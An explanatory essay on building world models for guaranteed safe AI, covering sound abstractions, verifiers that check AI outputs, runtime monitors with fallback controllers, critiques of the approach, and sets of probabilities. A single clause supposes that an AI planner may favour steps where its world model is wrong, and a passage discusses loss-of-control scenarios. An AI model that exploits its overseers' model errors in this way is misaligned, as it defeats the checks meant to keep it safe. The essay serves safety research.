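# Building world models trustworthy enough to verify safety against

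## World models, specifications and proofs

In work on safety guarantees for AI, a world model is a mathematical description of how a system's outputs change its surroundings, such as how switching on a heater changes the temperature of a tank, or how one aircraft's left turn changes its distance from another. Engineers need such a description to prove that a machine will not cause some bad outcome. The proof is about equations that represent the tank, so engineers must also look for reasons to think that the real tank stays within what the equations allow. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification within a model.

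Interest in proofs comes largely from the limits of testing, the usual alternative. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that testers can find failures but can't show that none remain. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Testers also have to assume that the conditions of use will resemble those of the test. A self-driving car's record of a million miles without trouble becomes a poor guide if human drivers learn to drive more aggressively around such cars.

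### The three-part design

Dalrymple and his co-authors call their approach guaranteed safe AI, and it has three parts. The world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states precisely which outcomes, or which probabilities of outcomes, are acceptable. The verifier checks the AI system, or a particular output of it, against the specification in the world model, and produces evidence that an outsider can audit. Each output has to pass the verifier before it can affect the world, so the guarantee doesn't depend on anyone understanding how the AI system works inside.

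A verifier may prove that the system always meets the specification, or give the weaker guarantee of a sound upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. The definition also allows an estimate that will converge to such a bound given enough computing time, though nobody may know how far off the estimate is at any given moment.

The clause of the definition that most affects the quality of the result is that the world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and should, if feasible, over-approximate them conservatively, which means erring on the side of allowing too much. The word "relevant" keeps the task finite. A specification about a tank's temperature requires modeling heat, whereas a specification that the tank must hurt nobody requires modeling pressure, the strength of the lid and the people in the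 room. The phrase "if feasible" permits models that may leave out something the real system can do, and a proof relative to such a model can fail in reality.

How much a world model must cover depends on the task. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating software from one programming language to another, where the world model holds little more than constraints on the program's inputs and on what an attacker can do. Their other examples include a medical adviser, which would need a model of the human body, and a system that proposes interventions to stabilise the climate.

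### Outputs and outcomes

Some claims about a program can be proved without a world model. For example, a mathematician can use a program's text and a definition of what each instruction does to prove that the program always returns its list in alphabetical order. Even this proof assumes that the hardware works as defined, and attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips. Proving that a program causes no harm also requires a model of its surroundings, because that is where harm happens and the program's text doesn't describe them.

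Aircraft collision avoidance shows the difference. ACAS Xu is a system under development for unmanned aircraft that tells them when to turn away from an intruder, and researchers replaced its very large lookup table with 45 small neural networks. Much of the work on verifying those networks checks claims about their outputs, for example that a network commands a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and closing. Whether the turn prevents a collision depends on how fast the aircraft turns, how fast the intruder approaches, and what the network commands a second later.

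Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore added a model of the two aircraft, with assumptions that favored the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors have no noise, and the aircraft follows every command exactly and immediately, turning at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. They then worked backwards from every possible near-collision to see whether any path led back to a starting position outside the system's range of about 60,000 feet. They found such paths within a minute, and when they replayed these with the original networks, the aircraft still came within 500 feet of each other. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's line of flight, and the system turned it back into the intruder's path.

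Bak and Tran did prove safety for a narrower range of conditions, in which the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. The proof covers a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid, and they note that this doesn't establish the safety of the original system. It also covers only aircraft that fly as the equations describe. Pilots who respond late and noisy sensors are unlikely to fix a defect that causes collisions under ideal conditions, but they could cause collisions that a proof under ideal conditions doesn't rule out.

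### A tank with a timer

A heated tank is a simple example of the whole method. The tank starts at 20 °C. While the heater is on, the tank warms by 1 to 3 degrees a minute, and a timer turns the heater off after 9 minutes. The specification is that the temperature stays below 50 °C. In the model, the tank can gain at most 3 × 9 = 27 degrees, so it never exceeds 47 °C, which proves that the model meets the specification.

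If the true rate can be 4 degrees a minute, perhaps because somebody fitted a stronger heater, the tank passes 50 °C halfway through the eighth minute and ends at 56 °C. Every step of the proof is still valid, but its premise about the heating rate is false for this tank, so the proof doesn't apply to it. The proof also assumes, less obviously, that warming stops the moment the timer cuts the power. A real heating element stays hot for a while, so an engineer would have to check that assumption as well.

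"Warms by 1 to 3 degrees a minute" can mean several things. A deterministic model allows one future for each starting point. For example, the tank warms by exactly 2 degrees a minute and ends at 38 °C. A probabilistic model allows many futures and gives each a probability. If the tank warms by 1, 2 or 3 degrees each minute with equal probability, independently of the other minutes, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 equally likely histories over nine minutes. Their average end point is also 38 °C, and only one reaches 47 °C.

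A nondeterministic model allows many futures and attaches no probabilities to them. If the rate may be anything between 1 and 3 degrees and may change at any moment, we can conclude only that the tank ends somewhere between 29 and 47 °C. Lee and Seshia's textbook *Introduction to Embedded Systems* gives the example of a pedestrian crossing. The designer of the traffic light doesn't want to model a city's foot traffic, so the model of the pedestrians allows one to arrive at any step, or none ever to arrive. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in general the same way, since an accurate and readable model of it may be out of reach.

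The specification "below 50" holds in all three models, but the choice of model matters a great deal for a stricter one, "below 45". The deterministic model satisfies it easily. In the probabilistic model, 55 of the 19,683 histories end at 45 °C or more, so the chance of a violation is about 0.28 per cent. In the nondeterministic model, the engineer can't prove the claim at all, because 47 °C is possible and the model doesn't assign it a probability.

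The 0.28 per cent figure depends on the assumption that the minutes are independent. If the mains voltage on a given day sets the same rate for all nine minutes, one run in three ends at 47 °C, even though the probabilities for any single minute are unchanged. The nondeterministic model covers both cases because it makes no assumption about how the minutes are related.

Which kind of model to use is mostly up to the modeller. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) gives the example of two planets, which can be described either deterministically or probabilistically, and attributes inherent randomness only to systems where quantum effects dominate. An older survey, *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008), instead treats determinism as an attribute of the system. Its example of a nondeterministic system is a device that chooses arbitrarily which of two simultaneous requests to serve first.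 Treating determinism as a property of the model fits the tank better, because the heater is the same object whichever description an engineer picks.

Dalrymple and colleagues make room for all of these in one formula. They write a world model as a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

where S is the set of states the world can be in, A the set of actions, and O the set of observations. Δ stands for the probability distributions over a set and P for the collection of its subsets. So for each state and action, the function returns a set of probability distributions over what the system observes next and what state the world is in next. The deterministic tank yields a single distribution with all its weight on one temperature, and the probabilistic tank a single distribution that spreads its weight. The nondeterministic tank yields many distributions, each with all its weight on one temperature.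 Mixtures fit too. An engineer might hold that the chance of a 3-degree minute is at most one half, whatever happened in earlier minutes, and decline to be more exact. The chance of reaching 47 °C is then at most (1/2)⁹, or about 0.2 per cent.

The other parts of the design use this function. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "cut the heater after nine minutes". The specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a number from 0 to 1. For the tank, that number could be 1 if every history the model allows stays below 50 °C and 0 otherwise. The verifier computes or estimates the number. The specification is capped at 1 so that a system can satisfy it completely and then have nothing to gain from optimizing further.

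### Soundness, precision and vacuity

A sound over-approximation is a model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. Suppose the real tank warms by 1.5 to 2.5 degrees a minute, so it never exceeds 42.5 °C. The model that allows 1 to 3 degrees a minute is then sound, because it includes every possible history of the tank. Anything that holds for every history in the model, such as staying below 50 °C, therefore also holds for the real tank.

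The inference works in only one direction. The model allows 47 °C but the real tank never gets there, so an alarm raised at 45 °C based on the model would be false. Verification of real systems has the same problem. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) presents a method that over-approximates both the neural network and the motion of the aircraft, then checks whether a near-collision is reachable. If none is reachable, the system is safe in the model, but a reachable one may be a result of the over-approximation. Bak and Tran consider this the main weakness of such methods for finding real failures.

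A model should also be precise, which means allowing as little as possible beyond what the real system does. With nine minutes of heating, the claim that the tank stays below 50 °C follows from any assumed maximum rate under 30 ÷ 9, or about 3.33 degrees a minute. If the true maximum is 2.5, any assumed maximum from 2.5 up to that limit gives a model that is both sound and precise enough for the proof. If the true maximum is 4, the claim is false, so no sound model can be used to prove it. An engineer who knows this can still change the design so that the heater cuts off after seven minutes, which keeps the tank at or below 48 °C. But on a slow day, at 1 degree a minute, the tank then only reaches 27 °C.

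If the model allows even higher rates, up to 10 degrees a minute, it is sound for almost any heater, but its bound rises to 110 °C. That bound is useless for an open tank of water, which boiling already limits to about 100 °C. With no limit on the rate, the model guarantees only that the probability of exceeding 50 °C is at most 1, which is true of any tank. A true bound too weak to be useful is called a vacuous guarantee. The opposite failure is a model that is precise but unsound. A model that assumes a rate of exactly 2 degrees a minute predicts a single temperature, 38 °C, for the tank that ends at 56 °C.

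*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach from within the group that proposed it, prioritises soundness. Its example is also a temperature. A model that predicts only "less than 50" can be accurate without being exact, and a safety guarantee needs accuracy first. This is right, but the window for the tank shows that the bound must also fall on the useful side of the specification.

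### Words with two meanings

People who build engineering simulations use "verification" in a different sense. Numerical verification checks that the computer solves the model's equations correctly. Suppose that a program simulates the tank at its fastest rate but, because of a bug, skips the last six seconds of heating. It reports 46.7 °C where the equations give 47 °C. Numerical verification is meant to catch this kind of error, and it doesn't involve the specification. Validation is a separate task that checks a model's predictions against measurements of the real system for a stated use. For the tank, validation takes a thermometer, and it would expose the stronger heater. A team could complete both formal and numerical verification without a mistake and still have a tank at 56 °C.

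"World model" has a second meaning in machine learning, where it usually refers to a system, often a neural network, that learns from data to predict the consequences of actions, and that an AI agent uses for planning. It may not be possible to prove claims against such a predictor. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey that draws on 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that nobody can infer the safety of these systems from predictive accuracy alone. For example, a learned model of the tank could forecast the final temperature to within half a degree on 999 days out of 1,000 and still be unable to represent the day when the heater runs at 4.

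### The question and two answers

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research aims and describes them as still challenging to construct. Opinions differ on whether people can build models of machines, living things and societies that are both sound and precise, so that a proof about the model is true of the world and also useful.

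One answer is that sound and useful models are achievable for the cases that matter. On this view, a model only has to bound what can happen, so modellers can leave open whatever they can't predict. A runtime monitor, which compares observations with the model during operation and triggers a fallback when they disagree, can catch some of the remaining errors, and AI tools will do much of the work. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) goes further and proposes that AI agents learn formally analysable models as they act.

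The other answer is that we can't build such models where we most need them. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes the critic Andrew Dickson, who argues that guarantees about the physical world can at best concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations of it". On this view, proofs about software are feasible, but they give little reason to expect proofs about a spacecraft landing on Mars, let alone a human body or an economy.

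## When a proof about a model holds in the world

Dickson is right that a proof about the heated tank is a proof about equations. To conclude something about the water, an engineer needs an argument with four premises.

1. The specification follows from the model. "Below 50 °C" follows from a start at 20 °C, a rate of at most 3 degrees a minute and nine minutes of heating.
2. The model allows everything the real system can do, as far as the variables in the specification are concerned. The tank's specification mentions only temperature, so the model can ignore the tank's colour.
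3. The real system starts and runs within the model's domain of validity, the range of conditions in which somebody has shown that the model predicts well enough for its use.
4. The system in use is the one that the proof describes.

If all four premises are true, the real tank stays below 50 °C. If one is false, the tank may still be fine, but the proof gives no reason to think so. The model excludes a heater that reaches 4 degrees a minute. Water that goes in at 25 °C can reach 52 °C even with the right heater. If a technician sets the timer to ten minutes, the system is no longer the one in the proof and can reach 50 °C. A computer can check that the specification follows from the model, but the other premises are claims about a physical object, so evidence for them has to come from measurement, inspection and physics.

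### The sound-abstraction condition

Dalrymple and colleagues state the requirement that the model cover the real system in a footnote. Let X be the set of states the real system can be in, and A the usually much smaller set of states in the model. The function f gives what the real system does next from each state in X, and g gives what the model does next from each state in A. An abstraction relation, a, lists the model states that describe each real state. The model is a sound abstraction if

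f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

The symbols apply from left to right. On the left, the real system takes a step and we then describe the result in the model's terms. On the right, we describe the real state first and then the model takes the step. The sign ⪯ means that the right side allows everything that can happen on the left.

The real state of the tank includes the temperature of the water, the temperature of the heating element, the mains voltage and much else. The model keeps only the water temperature and the timer. Suppose the water is at 30 °C and the real tank warms by 1.5 to 2.5 degrees a minute. A minute later the real water is somewhere between 31.5 and 32.5 °C, and the model allows anything from 31 to 33 °C, so the condition holds for this state. With the stronger heater, the real water can be at 34 °C and the condition fails. (In the footnote, g returns a single probability distribution for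 each state. The tank's model needs a set of them, which the general formula for world models allows.)

The condition has to hold for every state the real system can reach, including states that the model represents as identical. Take two tanks at 47 °C just after the timer cuts the power, one with a cold heating element and one with a hot element. The model predicts that both stay at 47 °C, but the tank with the hot element gets warmer. If measurements show that leftover heat adds at most 2 degrees, the engineer can change the model to allow for that. The bound then rises to 49 °C, and the proof still works.

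A model can match the long-run frequencies exactly and still fail the condition. Suppose the mains voltage sets the tank's warming rate for the whole day, while the earlier model treats the three rates as equally likely each minute. On a high-voltage day the tank is certain to warm by 3 degrees every minute, but the model gives this a probability of only one third each minute. An engineer therefore can't establish soundness from frequencies averaged over many days.

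In return, checking single steps is enough. If the model covers the starting state and every possible step, it also covers two steps in a row, and so on to the end of the nine minutes.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a "very ambitious" approach to proving the condition for a real object. People would prove that a world model is a sound abstraction of the basic laws of physics, and the specification would require the system to stay where those laws are known to be accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the computation to be immense, and they accept that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, since that also depends on the state of human cells. For the tank, engineers rely on measurements instead, which leave some chance that the model is wrong.

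### The chance that the model is wrong

In another footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues use that chance to bound the probability that a system is safe. Suppose the system runs for n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof shows that the system is safe in the model, it is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the tank, the model would be wrong if the water did something in that minute that the model excludes. The bound is cautious because it counts every such error as an accident, though most would do no harm.

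Small chances of error add up over long runs. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step, the lower bound on the probability that the proof holds in the world for a million steps is about 37 per cent. At one step a second, that is about eleven and a half days. To raise the bound to 99 per cent over the same period, the chance of error per step has to be about one in a hundred million.

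The formula multiplies the chances for the individual steps, so ε must limit the chance of an error at each step given that there has been none so far, whatever else has happened. That is a stronger assumption than "each step has a one-in-a-million chance of error". If exactly one of a million steps is bad, chosen at random, each step has a one-in-a-million chance of being bad, yet an error is certain. If instead there is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody fits the wrong heater before the run begins, and this alone decides whether all the steps are wrong or all are right, the run is free of error with probability 99.9999 per cent. The chance for each step taken by itself is the same in both cases, and it is compatible with any probability of an error-free run from zero to 99.9999 per cent. The assumption also has to hold for whatever actions the AI system chooses, and a system that plans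 with the model may favour the steps where the model is wrong.

If an engineer estimates ε, the chance of an error at each step, by watching the system, and the steps are independent, it takes about 300 million steps without an error to be 95 per cent confident that ε is below one in a hundred million. At one step a second, that is nine and a half years of testing, under conditions that match those of use. Long-run guarantees of this kind therefore require the testing that proofs were supposed to replace, unless physics or an inspection of the heater can supply ε.

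Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying a system for a limited time and shutting it down unless it passes verification again. If the model makes one error per million steps on average, a run of 10,000 steps has a 99 per cent chance of containing no errors. Over a hundred such runs in a row, the chance falls to 37 per cent, unless people use the breaks to find and correct errors in the model.

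### Moving the problem

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Dickson's objections, which concern the premises that a computer can't check. His example is the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its software was guaranteed only to run correctly in terms of its own design. The guarantee didn't cover the physics of landing, or a short circuit or defective transistor in the lander's computer. He adds that a proof about the world would need sufficiently detailed and complete data on initial conditions, and he asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. He also expects no guarantees against harmful DNA or misinformation.

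Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a more general complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches a complicated and partly unknown reality. He would rather people spent that time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

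He is right that the problem moves, but moving it can help a great deal when the new question is easier. The tank's proof replaces a question about every possible nine-minute history with a question about one number, the highest heating rate, which an engineer can measure. Replacing "will this drug hurt the patient?" with "is this model of the patient's body sound?" doesn't help if the second question is as hard as the first.

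Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that soundness matters more than exactness, which considerably weakens the objection about initial conditions. An exact prediction from a deterministic model needs complete data, but a bound on the outcome may need only a bound on the starting state. If the water enters at anything from 15 to 22 °C, the tank stays at or below 49 °C, and nobody needs to know more about the water than that. The reply is weaker where small differences in the starting state grow quickly, because the bound on the outcome soon allows almost anything. Ammann concedes this. She thinks the approach best suits domains that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electrical grids, and she doesn't recommend it for chatbots.

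One of Ammann's examples is less convincing. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, and the hardest thing to model was the soft rubber of the bat meeting the ball. Adding three simulated springs made the model good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But a robot can win with a model that is sometimes wrong, and such a model isn't good enough for a proof. Ammann notes that the springs have no certified error bound, and suggests that a monitor could switch to a backup controller when the data stray from the model.

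A commenter on the post, evidently Hatfield-Dodds, calls it "risible" to claim that sound, non-vacuous over-approximations are feasible, and wants a demonstration project. He also complains that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when defending feasibility, but current or near-future AI in general when arguing for importance. Another commenter replies that it is unfair to expect demonstrations less than a year after the paper.

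"Not feasible" is too strong as a general claim. The tank has a sound and useful model, and so does any machine whose worst behaviour engineers can bound with a margin. The complaint about the shifting scope is fairer, since success with tanks and grids is weak evidence about the systems that make people want guarantees. Runtime monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on premises about the world and a monitor can check some of them. The same comment says monitoring would be pointless "if you believed that we had a guarantee".

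### Two arguments for the feasibility of world models

In response to the worry that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety method relies on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong. A world model only makes these beliefs explicit. They conclude that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets its specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means.

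Testing relies on assumptions as much as proof does, but some methods assume less than others. Suppose an engineer fits a tank's heater with a fuse that cuts the power at 45 °C. The tank's safety now depends on the fuse and the heat left over after the power is cut, and the engineer no longer needs to know how fast the tank warms over nine minutes. This design still needs a model, but a much smaller one that is easier to test. A method that can't ensure safety may still make accidents rare, even if nobody can prove how rare, and a society that can't have proofs may reasonably want such methods. Making assumptions explicit helps only with the ones somebody thinks to write down. The tank's original model assumed that warming stops when the power does, but nobody had listed that assumption.

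Dalrymple and colleagues also argue from the worst loss-of-control scenarios, which involve an AI system that makes complicated plans and carries them out reliably. They infer that if AI systems can be powerful enough to be a serious danger, sufficiently accurate world models are possible.

This would follow if reliable action required accurate prediction, but often it doesn't. A thermostat holds a tank at 40 °C with no model of how fast the tank warms, because it keeps measuring and correcting. A planner also needs to find only one course of action that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything that could happen. Someone who wants to overheat the tank only needs to know that leaving the heater on long enough will do it, but proving that the tank stays cool requires an upper limit on the heating rate. Even if a dangerous AI system did have an accurate model, the model might be spread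 across the weights of a neural network, where people could neither read it nor prove anything with it. The argument does count against the view that the world is too chaotic to predict anything useful about it, but it doesn't show that people can have sound models in time to use them.

### Checking the model while the system runs

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) checks whether a model fits a system during operation, one step at a time, rather than trying to show in advance that it fits in every respect. Its running example is another tank, where a controller adjusts the flow of water in and out to keep the level between zero and a maximum. Suppose the maximum is 100 litres and the controller makes a new decision at least every 2 seconds. The model lets the controller drain up to 1 litre a second, or let water in no faster than would fill the remaining space in 2 seconds. At 99 litres,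 the inflow can be at most half a litre a second. A proof shows that no run of this model overflows if the level starts between 0 and 100 litres.

A further proof yields a test on two successive measurements, which passes only if the model could have got from the first to the second. For this tank, the test checks that the chosen flow was within the limits, that no more than 2 seconds have passed, and that the new level equals the old one plus the flow multiplied by the time. If the test passes, the model can reach the new level, so the proof covers it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on safety rules for self-driving cars, sets out the same reasoning for any model. The newly measured state is then the starting point for the next check.

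A simple gauge would show that the tank isn't overflowing now. The test also shows that the flow just chosen can't cause an overflow before the next measurement, if the water keeps behaving as it does in the model. If the test fails, the proof no longer applies and a fallback takes over, for instance by closing the inlet and opening the drain.

Real sensors are noisy, so a test that requires exact equality would fail constantly. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors measure only part of the state. The same paper explains why detection can come too late. A monitor can reject a bad decision before any valve moves, but it can detect a departure from the modelled physics only by measuring its effects. The system could recover if the fallback acted when the departure began, but the monitor detects it only later.

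Suppose the water is at 99 litres, the controller lets in half a litre a second, and a leaking pipe adds another half. The tank is full after 1 second, and the next measurement comes after 2. The monitor will correctly report that the model was wrong, but the tank will already have overflowed. The engineer can avoid this by planning for a maximum of 99 litres. A leak of half a litre a second can then add only 1 litre before the monitor detects it, and the drain removes water faster than the leak adds it. But this works only if the engineer knows that no leak will be larger. Mitsch and Platzer say that safety guarantees are impossible if the real system can be arbitrarily far from the model. Without a limit on the deviation, their monitors still detect errors at each measurement and trigger the fallback, but it may not prevent harm.

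Monitors of this kind are usually part of a Simplex design, in which a trusted backup controller can replace an untrusted one. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex monitors add a proof of their own correctness and check the physics as well as the controller. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends a variant called black-box simplex, which doesn't require a proof that the untrusted controller is always safe. At each step, a check predicts a little way ahead, and the backup takes over if the system would otherwise leave the region from which the backup can still recover.

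For the heated tank, the backup is to cut the power. If a minute of heating adds at most 3 degrees and leftover heat adds at most 2, the check can allow another minute whenever the water is below 45 °C. On a slow day, when the water heats at 1 degree a minute, the tank can reach 45 °C, whereas the nine-minute timer would have stopped it at 29 °C. This design is therefore more useful, and safer to rely on over long periods. It still needs a correct limit on how much the water can heat in one minute, and it also needs a working thermometer and a switch that opens. If the water actually heated at 4 degrees a minute, it could pass the check at 44.9 °C and end at 50.9 °C.

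Cutting the power is a good backup for a tank because a tank is safe without power. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can simply disable the controller of a moving car, so the car needs a backup that can bring it to a safe stop. A doctor who learns from a patient's reaction that the model was wrong can't take back the drug.

Some researchers have also worked to ensure that the system in use is the one in the proof. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) used three proof tools to build a chain of proofs from the model down to the program that runs on the machine, and evaluated it on off-the-shelf robots. The proofs don't establish that the physical surroundings behave as modeled, so monitors check that while the robot runs.

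### What went wrong in verified software

Distributed systems are a fairly easy test of the transfer argument because their surroundings consist mostly of other computer components with documented behaviour. In these systems, several servers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent when messages go missing or servers crash. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. It found 16 bugs through code review and tests with faulty networks and file systems.

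Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's server relied on a single read from a network connection returning a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part of the request arrived. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate could overwrite newer data with older data, and a lost update never reached the other server's users. In each case the proof was valid, but the model of the system's surroundings left out something that happens in practice.

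Three more bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could make the tools accept incorrect programs. The last two were in specifications. IronFleet's specification, for example, didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so the proof could hold for the running system without guaranteeing something its users wanted.

During more than eight months of work, Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for bugs in the protocols themselves, which the proofs covered, and found none. Mature unverified systems have many such bugs. This is good evidence that the proofs worked, but it comes from only three systems, all research prototypes, and the search may have missed some bugs. The study also left out faults in the operating system and the hardware.

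Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, report that people still disagree considerably about whether machine-checked proofs are practical for most software. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, a company that sells testing, describes a gap between specification and code. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a formal specification, but programmers who write their own versions still introduce bugs because nobody has proved that their code matches it.

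Much of this is easy to test. The code where Fonseca and colleagues found the 16 bugs is typically a few hundred lines long, and the testing tools they built for it detect 13 of them.

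## Sets of probabilities and infra-Bayesian learning

To prove that the heated tank stays below 50 °C, an engineer needs a limit on its heating rate. If the specification concerns the probability of harm, the engineer needs limits on probabilities, and often nobody knows the probabilities. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty they can't measure. Theorists now use "Knightian uncertainty" for uncertainty that no single probability expresses.

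Daniel Ellsberg gave the standard example in 1961. One urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A second urn holds 50 of each. You win £100 if you draw a ball of the colour you bet on. Many people prefer to bet on the second urn, whichever colour they have to choose. No single probability of drawing red from the first urn explains this. Someone who thinks red has less than an even chance there must think black has more, and so should prefer the first urn when betting on black.

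A set of probabilities does explain it. Suppose a person's set includes every chance of red from 0 to 1 in the first urn, and the person judges each bet by its lowest average payout across the set. A bet on either colour is then worth £0 in the first urn and £50 in the second. If the person learns that at most 25 of the balls in the first urn are red, the chance of red is between 0 and 0.25, and a bet on black pays at least £75 on average.

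A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, all of which are treated as possible. "Closed" means that the set includes its own boundary, so there is a lowest value and not just a limit that the values approach. "Convex" means that it includes every mixture of its members. If somebody may have tossed a coin to choose between an urn with 25 red balls and one with 75, the chance of red is one half, so a person who allows 0.25 and 0.75 should allow one half as well. For a credal set C and a numerical quantity f, such as a payout, the lower and upper expectations are

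E̲[f] = min over P in C of E_P[f], and E̅[f] = max over P in C of E_P[f].

The average for a mixture lies between the averages for its parts, so adding mixtures to a set changes neither number.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) credits Isaac Levi with helping to establish sets of probabilities as representations of belief, and Peter Walley with one of the standard foundations for reasoning with them. Walley interprets the lower expectation of a gamble as the most a person would pay for it, and the upper expectation as the least they would sell it for. Someone who knows nothing about the first urn may refuse both to buy the £100 bet for £30 and to sell it for £70.

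### A fault with an uncertain rate

Suppose a machine develops a fault on any given day with a probability between 0.001 and 0.01, whatever happened on earlier days. At the low end, the chance of at least one fault in 100 days is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. At the high end, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The chance stays between these limits even if the daily probability varies within its range.

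An engineer who wants a single number could assume that the daily probability stays the same for all 100 days and put a uniform prior on it, which treats every value in the range as equally likely. The answer is then about 40 per cent. If the engineer instead thinks the daily probability is as likely to lie between 0.001 and 0.002 as between 0.002 and 0.004, and so on up the range, the answer is about 30 per cent. Nothing in the description of the machine favours either prior.

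With the range, a verifier can prove that the chance of a fault within 100 days is at most 65 per cent, and disprove that it is at most 5 per cent, since it is at least 9.5 per cent. The verifier can neither prove nor disprove that the chance is at most 50 per cent. With the uniform prior, the chance comes out at 40 per cent, so the verifier accepts the 50 per cent claim. The 40 per cent is a correct average for a large stock of machines whose fault rates are spread evenly over the range, but the 50 per cent claim is false for a machine whose daily rate is 0.01.

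The choice also affects how long the machine may run. If the chance of a fault has to stay below 5 per cent, the machine may run for five days under the range and nine under the uniform prior. At a daily rate of 0.01, the chance of a fault over nine days is 8.6 per cent.

### The worst case, one step at a time

Most systems have more than two conditions and involve choices. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. An interval Markov decision process gives only a range for each of these probabilities. More generally, *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) defines a robust Markov decision process as a set of Markov decision processes that differ in their transition probabilities. A verifier then looks for the highest probability of harm that any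 member of the set allows.

*Crisp Supra-Decision Processes*, a post in an introductory series, uses a toy example about tigers in Sumatra. If conservationists do nothing for a year, the local population dies out with a probability between 0.08 and 0.2, depending on how well its groups are connected, which is hard to measure and changes over time. We can bound the chance of extinction over three years without intervention by working backwards. With one year left, the worst case is 0.2. With two years left, the population may die out in the first year, with probability 0.2, or survive and face 0.2 again, so the worst case is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. With three years left, it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.36, or about 49 per cent. The same calculation with 0.08 gives a lower limit of about 22 per cent.

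If there are several possible actions, the recursion also picks the best one at each step:

V_t(s) = min over a of max over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V_{t+1}(s′)

Here V_t(s) is the worst-case probability of harm from state s at time t, U(s, a) is the set of distributions that the model allows after action a in state s, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Theorists describe the "max" as the move of an imaginary opponent, called nature, who picks the worst distribution in the set. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that repeating the one-step calculation converges to the right answer in problems that have no final date and give later losses less weight.

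The recursion is exact only if nature can choose independently for each state and action, an assumption called (s, a)-rectangularity. This suits the tigers, because their connections change from year to year, but it suits a machine with one fixed unknown less well. Suppose a machine starts cold and then runs hot, and nobody knows whether its oil is thick or thin. Thick oil causes a fault with probability 0.1 in the cold stage and 0.01 in the hot stage, and thin oil does the reverse. With either oil, the chance of a fault is 1 − 0.9 × 0.99, or about 11 per cent. The recursion lets the oil be thick when the machine is cold and thin when it is hot, so it gives 19 per cent.

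That bound is sound, since it covers both real possibilities, but a verifier who uses it can't prove that the chance is at most 15 per cent. One remedy is to make the oil part of the state, so that nature chooses it once, at the start. This doubles the number of states, and each further unknown multiplies the number again. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, prove that the general problem without rectangularity is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for every case, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

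### News that widens the range

New information can widen the range of probabilities that a credal set gives an event, whatever the information turns out to be. Statisticians call this dilation. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and, separately, a coin of unknown bias, and shows you neither. The chance that the fair coin landed heads is one half. You then learn whether the two coins match. If the unknown coin lands heads with probability q, the probability of two heads is q/2 and the probability of a match is 1/2, so the chance that the fair coin landed heads is q if they match and 1 − q if they differ. Either could be anything from 0 to 1, because what you learned ties the fair coin's result to that of a coin whose bias you don't know.

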